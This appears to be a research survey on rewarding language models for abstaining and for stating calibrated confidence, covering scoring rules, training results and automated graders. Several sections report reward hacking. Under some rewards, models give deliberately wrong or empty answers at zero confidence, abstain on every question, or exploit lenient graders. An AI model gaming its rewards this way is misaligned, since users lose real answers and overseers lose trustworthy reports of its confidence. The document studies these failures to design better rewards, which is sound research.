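Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it abstains exactly when its chance of being correct is below the stated threshold. A tester can check this by asking the same questions under several thresholds. As $t$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model should drop its least reliable answers first, and at $t = 0.9$ no more than about a tenth of its remaining answers should be wrong. This test doesn't require the model to state a probability, or the tester to add up the model's probabilities for every wording of the same answer.

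Kalai and colleagues also want the main tests to adopt this change. They argue that a few separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many prominent ones that reward guessing.

The published code for a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*, sets up a test of whether existing models follow such instructions. It runs four frontier models on all of SimpleQA with different instructions about abstaining. Simpler instructions have not always worked. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

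Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found something similar on MedMCQA, a collection of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as an option and told two small models to choose it unless they were certain. Granite, with 2 billion parameters, chose it 6.6% of the time and answered 48.6% of the questions wrongly. Qwen, with 4 billion, chose it 7.3% of the time and answered 27.3% wrongly. An instruction to answer only when certain is vaguer than a stated penalty, and larger models may follow both kinds of instruction better. But for models like these, the developer probably has to penalize wrong answers during training.

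### Training with three-valued rewards

*Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) describes an early attempt. Its system, developed with the voice assistant Alexa in mind, answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which named relations link people, places and things. If no link connected France directly to its capital, the system might go from France to its president and then to the city where he lives. Earlier systems of this kind always gave an answer, but for 15.6% of the questions in Alexa's own data, the answer could not be reached within the permitted number of steps.

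Godin and colleagues added a "no answer" node that the system could step to from anywhere. When they rewarded "no answer" as highly as a correct answer, the system learned to choose it every time. The formula above predicts this result, because that reward puts the threshold at 1. They then tried a positive reward for correct answers, 0 for "no answer" and a negative reward for errors.

On a public set of questions, the system trained this way declined to answer about 42%. It got 40% of the rest right, compared with 25% for the version that always answered. Out of every 100 questions, it gave about 40 fewer wrong answers and only 1.3 fewer correct ones.

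The rewards behind this result were 10 for a correct answer and −0.1 for a wrong one, which put the threshold at about 0.01. With a threshold that low, an optimal policy would almost never abstain. The version that always answered would have scored higher under these rewards, with 240 points per 100 questions against 231. Godin and colleagues had chosen the two values by trial, to maximise a combination of how often the system answered and how often its answers were right. The system probably learned to abstain anyway because an untrained system exploring a graph of 14,505 entities rarely reaches the right one, while "no answer" is always one step away. So training produced a better system than fully optimising the rewards would have, and the rewards can't be taken as a measure of how bad an error is.

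*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. It used GRPO, a training method that samples several responses to the same question and makes each more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. Suppose the samples are a wrong answer and "I don't know". If both earn −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention earns 0, it is above average and becomes more likely.

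Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let it consult retrieved documents. With a two-valued reward that treated abstentions as errors, the model got 60.3% of the test questions right and 39.5% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. With a three-valued reward that scored abstentions separately from errors, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong. The three-valued reward therefore led to about 20 fewer errors and fewer than four fewer correct answers per 100 questions, which is a good trade if an error does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

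Most of the model's abstentions were appropriate. It abstained on 84.5% of a subset of questions that almost no method could answer. It did less well on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions it had not seen in training. It got 15.0% of these right and 15.9% wrong, so at λ = 1 it would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on every question.

Wei and colleagues also trained versions with other rewards for abstaining. The last two columns here score each version at two penalties.

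| Reward for abstaining | Threshold t | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance. But they measure truthfulness as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which is the score at λ = 1, and 0 is the reward that matches that penalty. The version trained with 0.5 is better for users who think an error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Each increase in the reward led the model to abstain more and make fewer errors.

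#### The same reward on different models

Jha and colleagues ran a similar test on their two smaller models, again with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Each cell gives the percentages of medical questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained on.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold t | Granite (2 billion parameters) | Qwen (4 billion parameters) |
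|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The top row fits the theory, since a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, which meets the threshold of 0.25. In the bottom row, Granite stopped answering entirely. Some of this abstention was reasonable, because it got fewer than half of the questions right to begin with. But when it trained with a reward of 0, it still answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 of them right, or 71%, so answering some questions would probably have earned it more than abstaining even at a threshold of 0.65.

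Qwen, by contrast, scored lower at λ = 1 when its training reward matched that penalty (28.7) than when it was trained with a reward of 0.3 (37.7). Before any training, Qwen with the "I don't know" option scored 38.1. The test set had only about 100 questions, so gaps of nine or ten points could be chance, but these results don't suggest that training brought Qwen close to the optimal policy.

The effect of a reward for abstaining depends on how readily the model abstains before it is trained with that reward. On competition mathematics, where the model writes its own answer, Granite initially said "I don't know" on 0.03% of the problems. Training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining left the rate at zero, because the model hardly ever sampled an abstention that the training could reinforce. Jha and colleagues then taught another copy to say "I don't know" to problems it had got wrong, and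 afterwards trained it with the same reward, and so the same threshold. That copy abstained on 81.2% of the problems and solved 8.6%, while the first copy solved 66%.

A model's starting behaviour can also limit how often it learns to abstain. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, in which Qwen3-8B learned to abstain on just over half of a set of factual questions, gave abstentions the same full point as correct answers. That puts the threshold at 1, as in the experiment where Godin and colleagues' system stopped answering. Yet Qwen3-8B abstained on only 27.5% of the harder science questions in GPQA. The paper's explanation is that the easiest way to earn more reward while changing the model little is to keep its confident answers and replace the doubtful ones with abstentions.

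A KL penalty can produce exactly this effect. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\bar R/\tau}$, where $\bar R$ is its expected reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model starts out answering a question 99% of the time and abstaining 1% of the time. Abstention becomes the more likely response when

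$$0.01\,e^{1/\tau} > 0.99\,e^{p/\tau}, \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - p > \tau \ln 99 \approx 4.6\,\tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, that happens when $p$ is below about 0.54. The rewards alone would put the threshold at 1, but the model's tendency to answer lowers it by almost half.

#### Rewards that vary with difficulty

Some newer methods vary the reward for abstaining by question. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the 1, 0 and −1 scheme for fixing the threshold at 0.5 regardless of the question's difficulty. It instead estimates $p$ from the share of sampled attempts that succeed. Abstaining earns 1 if all attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

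This change leaves the threshold at $p = 0.5$. Below it, an attempt has a negative expected reward and abstaining now has a positive one, and above it the signs are reversed. The change widens the gap in expected reward between the better choice and the worse one, which may well speed up learning. A fixed threshold is not a flaw in itself, because a harder question already has a lower $p$, and the threshold should change only when how harmful an error is changes.

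Wei and colleagues tried a related approach, giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The truthfulness score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model learned.

### Whose penalty?

No single penalty suits every question, because a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than one about a film's release date. Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose testing whether a model can follow whatever confidence threshold it is given. A hospital could then set a threshold of 0.95 and a quiz app could set one of 0.3, using the same model. Alternatively, the model could state its confidence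 as a number and let each user apply a threshold.

Chatbot users, however, don't usually state a penalty with their questions. A developer can put one in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words, but someone still has to choose the number. If the developer knows roughly how much errors harm different users, they can set λ to the users' average penalty. The expected reward is linear in λ, so the policy that is best for the average penalty is also best for the mixture of users.

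Suppose half of the users have λ = 1 and half have λ = 9, and the system can't tell them apart. The average penalty is 5, which puts the threshold at 0.83. Averaging the two groups' thresholds would give 0.7, which is too low. When the system answers at $p = 0.7$, the first group gains 0.4 points per question and the second loses 2, an average loss of 0.8. The default threshold is therefore closer to the one that suits the users with the most to lose, and the others get fewer answers than they would like. A test that states its penalties can't show whether a developer has chosen this default well, so the same questions also need to be asked with no penalty stated.

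Penalties could also make models useless by teaching them to decline too much. Granite's 100% is one example. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training with fixed three-valued rewards, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several groups have run into such obstacles. The scoring rule itself doesn't favour abstaining, though, since at λ = 1, abstaining on a question with $p = 0.9$ loses an expected 0.8 points. If "I don't know" leaves users worse off than the rule assumes, perhaps because they have nowhere else to look, the developer can penalise abstention too. Deducting 0.2 for each abstention at λ = 1 lowers the threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.4.

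How the model learns to abstain also matters. Wei and colleagues compared their three-valued reward with R-Tuning, which trains a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it has failed. They tested both models on school mathematics problems, a subject not included in this training. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, about as many as before training.

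Three values are in any case a coarse description of what users care about. Kalai and colleagues concede that their categories ignore the size of an error, as well as responses that hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. A reply that puts a bridge's opening in 1932 when it was 1931 loses as many points as one that says 1832. To separate them, the developer needs a penalty for each kind of error, $\lambda_i$, and the system should answer when

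$$p > \sum_i q_i \lambda_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of making an error of kind $i$. With a penalty of 0.5 for a near miss and 10 for a dangerous mistake, an answer with $p = 0.8$ is worth giving if the remaining 0.2 is all near misses. If half of that 0.2 is dangerous, the expected penalty is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 and the system should abstain.

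## Rewarding stated confidence

A system that states its confidence, as in "1931, 70% confident", lets each user set their own threshold for accepting an answer. This helps only if the number is accurate, so the developer needs a reward that is highest on average when the system states the true probability that its answer is correct.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a system gives an answer and states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. An obvious penalty is the distance between $c$ and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the answer's correctness probability is $p$, the average penalty is

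$$p(1-c) + (1-p)c = p + (1-2p)c.$$

This is a straight line in $c$, so its lowest point is at one end. With $p = 0.3$, stating 0 loses 0.3 on average and stating the true 0.3 loses 0.42, so the penalty rewards exaggeration.

Squaring the distance fixes this. The squared distance is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Its average is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

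The first term is zero only when $c = p$, and the second doesn't depend on the stated confidence. When $p = 0.3$, the average loss is 0.21 for honestly stating 0.3 and 0.57 for claiming 0.9.

A score is a proper scoring rule if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper. It deducts $-\ln c$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. The slope of its average loss is $(c-p)/(c(1-c))$, so the loss is again lowest at $c = p$. The two scores differ most on extreme claims. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence loses just under 1 point under the Brier score and 6.9 under the logarithmic score, and at 100% the logarithmic loss is infinite.

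Language models usually state rounded figures, but rounding has little effect on the reward. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, prove that under the Brier score the best policy is to state the available value nearest to $p$. Rounding to whole percentages lowers the expected reward by at most 0.005², or 0.000025 points.

### Deliberate errors

A proper scoring rule makes it optimal for the system to state its confidence honestly, but the answer that scores best can still be a bad one. Asked when a bridge opened, the system could reply "in the year 3000" and state a confidence of 0. The answer is certain to be wrong, so the confidence is correct and the Brier loss is 0. An honest attempt with a probability $p = 0.3$ of being right has an expected loss of 0.21, and one with $p = 0.9$ has an expected loss of 0.09.

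Adding a point for a correct answer removes the advantage of the deliberate error. An honest answer then earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which is 0.09 when $p = 0.3$, while the deliberate error still earns 0. But if a developer doubles the Brier loss to emphasize calibration, an honest answer earns $p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p$ on average, which is −0.12 when $p = 0.3$. The deliberate error then earns more for every $p$ below 0.5.

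| Reward | Honest answer with p = 0.3 | Deliberate error with confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier loss | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the Brier loss | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the logarithmic loss | −0.31 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let a correct answer earn $M$, and let the scoring rule deduct $S(c,1)$ if the answer is correct and $S(c,0)$ if it is wrong. An honest system earns

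$$Mp - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0).$$

As $p$ rises, this changes at the rate $M - [S(p,1) - S(p,0)]$. (The stated confidence changes too, but at the honest value a small change in it has no effect on the expected loss.) A more likely answer is therefore always at least as good as a less likely one if $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ never exceeds $M$. For the Brier score this difference is $1 - 2p$, so one point for correctness is just enough. For the logarithmic score it is $\ln((1-p)/p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed $M$ is enough.

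Armstrong and O'Rourke had given a closely related reward in 2017, for an oracle that names the most likely value of some quantity and states its probability $c$. For any increasing convex function $G$, the oracle in effect earns $G(c) + (1-c)G'(c)$ if the value is right and $G(c) - cG'(c)$ if it is wrong. An oracle that honestly states its probability $p$ earns $G(p)$ on average, and because $G$ is increasing, it does best to name the most likely value. With $G(c) = c^2$, the reward is correctness minus the Brier loss, which is $1 - (1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. Their oracle receives this reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, but that doesn't change the algebra.

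### Training for correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues trained language models with a reward of correctness minus the Brier loss, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it, and states its confidence. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. To make many answers uncertain, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

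They measured the results with expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence, found the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% but whose answers are right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.3.

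| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained with the 1-and-0 rule | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower, but that is only nine questions in a test of 1,000 and could easily be chance. On the six other sets, which cover trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense, training with the 1-and-0 rule worsened calibration while RLCR improved it, although RLCR's average error of 0.21 is still large.

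A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidences are uninformative. If it gets 62% of its answers right and always gives 62% confidence, its calibration error would be about zero, but users couldn't tell which answers to trust. Its average Brier loss would be about 0.24. RLCR's was 0.21, so its confidences did distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but only moderately well. Given one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, the RLCR model would give higher confidence to the correct one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the model trained with the 1-and-0 rule. On a set of common-sense questions that every model got about 90% right, the 1-and-0 model looked well calibrated only because it gave 85–100% confidence to every answer.

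Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the model trained with the 1-and-0 rule to write an analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error was only 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

Training with half a point for abstaining also did less for calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the resulting model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. This makes sense, since such a reward only teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being correct is above one threshold. They add that a model trained this way may stop attempting hard questions and so stop improving.

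RLCR gave similar results with other subjects and models. After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, the RLCR model got 72.7% of the mathematics test questions right, compared with 72.9% under the 1-and-0 rule, and its calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On other subjects, it got 50.9% right instead of 52.5%, and its calibration error was 0.25 instead of 0.49. On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.09 instead of 0.38 with OLMo-2, and 0.23 instead of 0.36 with Qwen3-8B.

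Damani and colleagues trained one variant to imitate analyses written by a stronger model before training it with RLCR on mathematics. Its calibration was the best of all, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, which the reward doesn't explain. A short warning in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

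#### Keeping the score away from the answer

Damani and colleagues also tested the Brier loss alone, starting from a model already trained for accuracy. Accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they applied the same loss only to the part of the response after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. The loss no longer trained the model's choice of answer, so it could not directly reward a deliberate error.

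ConfTuner is based on the same separation but uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. After the model answers, a program reads the probability the model gives to each possible confidence from 0% to 100% and calculates the average Brier loss, weighted by those probabilities, which training then reduces. Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that set and four others. The average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike RLCR, ConfTuner isn't designed to improve the answers, so it suits a model that already answers well enough.

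### Conditions on the two rewards

RLCR gives the same point for correctness at every confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, drop that restriction. They let a correct answer earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one $g(c)$, where both are smooth functions of the stated confidence, and show that honest best efforts are optimal exactly when:

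1. $c f'(c) + (1-c) g'(c) = 0$ for every $c$ between 0 and 1;
2. $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as $c$ increases;
3. $f(c) \ge g(c)$ as $c$ approaches 0.

Under condition 1, moving the stated confidence slightly away from the true probability has no effect on the expected reward. Condition 2 ensures that the expected reward is highest there, not lowest, so the two conditions together make honesty optimal. Condition 3 rules out deliberate errors, because an honest system's expected reward rises with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. By condition 2, this gap is smallest at the lowest confidence, so a developer only has to check it there.

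Correctness minus the Brier loss just passes, because both rewards are 0 at $c = 0$. Doubling the Brier loss gives $f(0) = -1$ and $g(0) = 0$, so the scheme fails because a correct answer stated with zero confidence gets a lower reward than a wrong one. The plain 1-and-0 rule also passes, but only weakly, because its reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

#### Accuracy by difficulty

Tan and colleagues call a deliberate error of this kind "confidence reward hacking" and tested whether it happens in training. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs randomly removed from each question. Questions that lost a relevant paragraph were harder. The table gives the accuracy on this dataset.

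| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus the Brier loss | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Without a reward for correctness, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset. With the doubled Brier loss, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory, since a deliberate error increases the expected reward only when $p$ is below 0.5. The logarithmic loss reduced accuracy more, which the theory also predicts because the corresponding limit is about 0.65. Some of the resulting responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

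However, the calculation doesn't predict every result. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to about zero with either of these rewards, even on the easiest problems. On another mathematics set, BigMath, doubling the Brier loss made almost no difference, although the model solved only about a third of the hardest problems. Damani and colleagues had seen a similar contrast with the logarithmic loss. In an artificial task, a model that had to predict a random draw from five options almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, but their model trained on HotpotQA with the same loss still got 59.5% of the test questions right. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model, while Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

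A developer could easily miss the problem because, as Tan and colleagues point out, overall accuracy can rise during training while the model gives up on some questions. The developer therefore needs to look at the hard questions separately.

The logarithmic score is still usable if the size of the loss and the range of confidences are limited. When Tan and colleagues cut the loss to about a fifth and kept confidences between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%, the accuracies in the table's three columns returned to 62.7%, 42.0% and 20.9%. Within these limits, the loss is too small to outweigh the point for a correct answer.

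### Averaging over answering thresholds

A reward for confidence can also come directly from the scheme for abstentions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and two universities, starts from Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the threshold in the question. For each training question, Wu and colleagues drew a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1, stated it to the model and deducted $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. This failed in preliminary tests on competition mathematics. The model refused at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and it refused too often even at $t = 0$, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues blame the noise that varying the threshold adds to training. Large penalties probably added to that noise, since a single wrong answer at $t = 0.99$ loses 99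 points.

Their alternative is to have the model state a confidence $c$ and leave the threshold to a program, which passes the answer on if $c$ is at least $t$ and otherwise replaces it with "I don't know". The reward is then the average over all the thresholds a user might have. To calculate it, use the version of the scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. With thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns

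$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = c + \frac{1-c^2}{2},$$

and a wrong one earns only the part for abstentions, $(1-c^2)/2$. Doubling both rewards and subtracting 1 gives $2c - c^2$ and $-c^2$. Since $2c - c^2 = 1 - (1-c)^2$, this is once again correctness minus the Brier loss. RLCR therefore trains a model to do well on average for users whose thresholds are evenly spread.

Other assumptions about users give other rewards. For example, if most thresholds are near 0 or near 1, Wu and colleagues' method gives a version of the logarithmic score with limits on the confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme that meets their conditions is a weighted average of this kind, apart from fixed amounts for correct and wrong answers. A developer who doesn't know how to choose $f$ and $g$ can therefore ask instead how sure users need to be before they act on an answer.

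Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. They compared the ratio of correct to wrong answers across all thresholds with the ratio when the model answers everything. The logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for Qwen3-4B and 0.207 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, using the thresholds multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for Qwen3-4B and 1.2 for GPT-5. These figures measure how much each model gains from withholding its doubtful answers, so they don't mean Qwen3-4B made fewer errors than GPT-5.

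The small model was not trained on SimpleQA's factual questions, but its calibration error on them was similar to Grok-4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Its accuracy was much lower, and a model that knows few of the answers can be well calibrated just by always stating low confidence. The result still suggests that a model can learn to judge its answers on one subject and apply the skill to another.

Some training methods already estimate confidence, because they use a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward a response will get. Under the 1-and-0 rule, this prediction is an estimate of $p$. Wu and colleagues found this estimate to be a strong baseline, and it doesn't require the model to write a number.

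### Overconfident and underconfident models

Schemes that make honesty optimal can still penalize dishonesty differently. Under the Brier loss, overstating or understating $p$ by 0.2 adds 0.04 points to the average loss. Tan and colleagues compare this with a scheme that awards $c$ for a correct answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If $p = 0.7$, claiming 0.9 lowers the average score under this scheme by 0.13 points and claiming 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05, so a model that can't judge $p$ exactly is safer understating it.

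This scheme also averages over evenly spread thresholds, but it uses the original rewards of 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$. The large penalties at high thresholds give cautious users more weight. A user with a threshold of 0.9 counts ten times as much as one with a threshold of 0, whereas the two count equally under the rescaled rewards above.

Tan and colleagues order a series of such schemes from those that punish underconfidence more to those that punish overconfidence more. Rewarding correctness alone is the limit of the schemes at the first end. In theory, a perfectly trained model would state the same confidence under every scheme except correctness alone, which ignores confidence. But training stops short of the optimal policy, so the order is useful in practice. Models trained with schemes that punish overconfidence more tended to be less overconfident. This held for three small models, except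 when one of them trained on DeepMath, an exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted responses.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. On the easy DeepMath problems, Qwen 2.5 3B got 53.1% right after training for correctness alone, 51.1% with correctness minus the Brier loss, and only 33.1% with the scheme that gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. This may be because the third scheme gives little reward for progress on hard questions. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the expected reward for correctness alone, 0.03 when the Brier loss is subtracted, and about 0.016 under the third scheme. Training for correctness first might reduce this problem, though Damani and colleagues suspect that models trained that way are a poor starting point for learning calibration.

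### Several candidate answers

A single answer with 50% confidence says nothing about the other 50%. A doctor deciding which tests to order would want to know the other likely diagnoses as well. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, therefore train a model to give $K$ different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is one point for every correct answer minus the average Brier loss across the list. An answer with probability $p_i$, honestly stated, adds

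$$p_i - \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K}$$

to the expected reward. This amount increases with $p_i$, so the optimal list contains the $K$ most likely answers.

For the bridge question, where 1931, 1932 and 1913 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, listing all three years with those confidences earns $1 - 0.62/3$, or about 0.79. Replacing 1913 with the year 3000 at a confidence of 0 lowers the reward to about 0.65. The model can't improve its score by listing dozens of years, because the developer fixes the length of the list.

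Puri and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B and lists of three answers, comparing it with sampling three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. On DDXPlus, a collection of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the method raised a measure of how many correct answers each set contained from 0.65 to 0.77, with 63% less text. On MBPP, a collection of programming tasks, it raised the same measure from 0.89 to 1.38.

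The accuracy of the answer listed first rose from 27% to 48% on the programming tasks but fell from 55% to 43% on DDXPlus. For someone who will act on only one diagnosis, the model trained to give a single answer was therefore better. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the list, so it doesn't favour putting the most likely answer first, although Puri and colleagues found that the models usually did so.

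The confidences also need a different interpretation when several answers can be correct, since their total can then exceed 1. When only one can be correct, they should add up to at most 1, and Puri and colleagues enforce this with an extra reward for the format. In one of their sample responses, about a patient who was coughing up blood, the model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. It seems to have divided a total of 1 among them, as though only one could count as correct.

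### What a stated confidence means

Longer lists don't remove the assumption that each answer is either wholly right or wholly wrong, which Tan and colleagues name as a limitation of their results. If a grader can give partial credit, the Brier loss is lowest when the stated confidence equals the expected mark. A confidence of 0.5 could then mean either that the answer has an even chance of being right or that it is certainly half right, and a user deciding whether to rely on the answer would need to know which.

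Wu and colleagues try to handle longer responses by having the model state its confidence in each step of a solution, so that the interface can highlight the doubtful ones. They had no labels showing whether each step was correct, so they trained the model only on whether the final answer was correct. As a result, when a solution contains a correct step but later goes wrong, the model can learn to state lower confidence in steps like that one.

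Another problem is how to handle questions that the system can't answer. Under correctness minus the Brier loss, "I don't know" earns at most 0 if the grader marks it wrong, while a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average if the system states its confidence honestly. The optimal policy is therefore to guess every time and state a low confidence. If the grader instead accepts "not enough information" as the right answer to a faulty question, the system should give that reply with a confidence near 1. Tan and colleagues leave open which behaviour is better. The choice matters because users may remember a guess and forget the low confidence stated with it.

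Finally, the reward depends on the grader's verdict, which can be wrong. Suppose the grader accepts every correct answer and one in five wrong answers. An answer with $p = 0.5$ then has a 0.6 chance of being marked correct, so stating a confidence of 0.6 earns the highest expected reward. A perfectly trained system would be calibrated to the grader's verdicts, and a test that used the same grader would show no calibration error.

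## Checking answers automatically

Training a model can require grades for hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers usually have a program or another model grade them. The model being trained is then rewarded for any answer the grader accepts, including some wrong ones. Some grading errors only slow training, but others teach the model to stop answering the question.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is exact match, which checks whether the answer matches the one in the answer key, usually ignoring capital letters and punctuation. It works well for multiple-choice letters, years and names with only one spelling. But it marks "0.5" wrong if the key has "1/2".

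A mathematical equivalence checker extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it equals the one in the key. Its rules can't cover every case. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that a checker may not recognise "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as the same answer. They tested three popular checkers on responses that GPT-4o had already marked. Over 99% of the accepted answers were correct, but the checkers rejected up to 22% of correct answers on one hard set of mathematics problems and over 40% on general science questions.

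A checker's configuration can also affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, cites an audit by Xin of four configurations of common mathematical checkers. One configuration accepted 53.8% of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms, while another accepted 95.2% of the same answers. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

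For programming questions, the grader runs the submitted program on a set of tests. It can accept any number of different correct programs, but it also accepts wrong programs whose mistakes the tests miss.

A model judge reads the question, the answer key and the response, and decides whether the response's answer matches the key. It can handle different wordings, units and short explanations, but it tends to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% (wrong answers accepted) and a false-negative rate of 16.2% (correct answers rejected). A rule-based checker had rates of 0% and 10.4%. Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of checker by giving a judge only the answers that the rules had rejected. A model trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared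 with 55.0% with the rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

Open questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no single correct answer to check against. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "advises the user to see a doctor" or "makes no false claims". A model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

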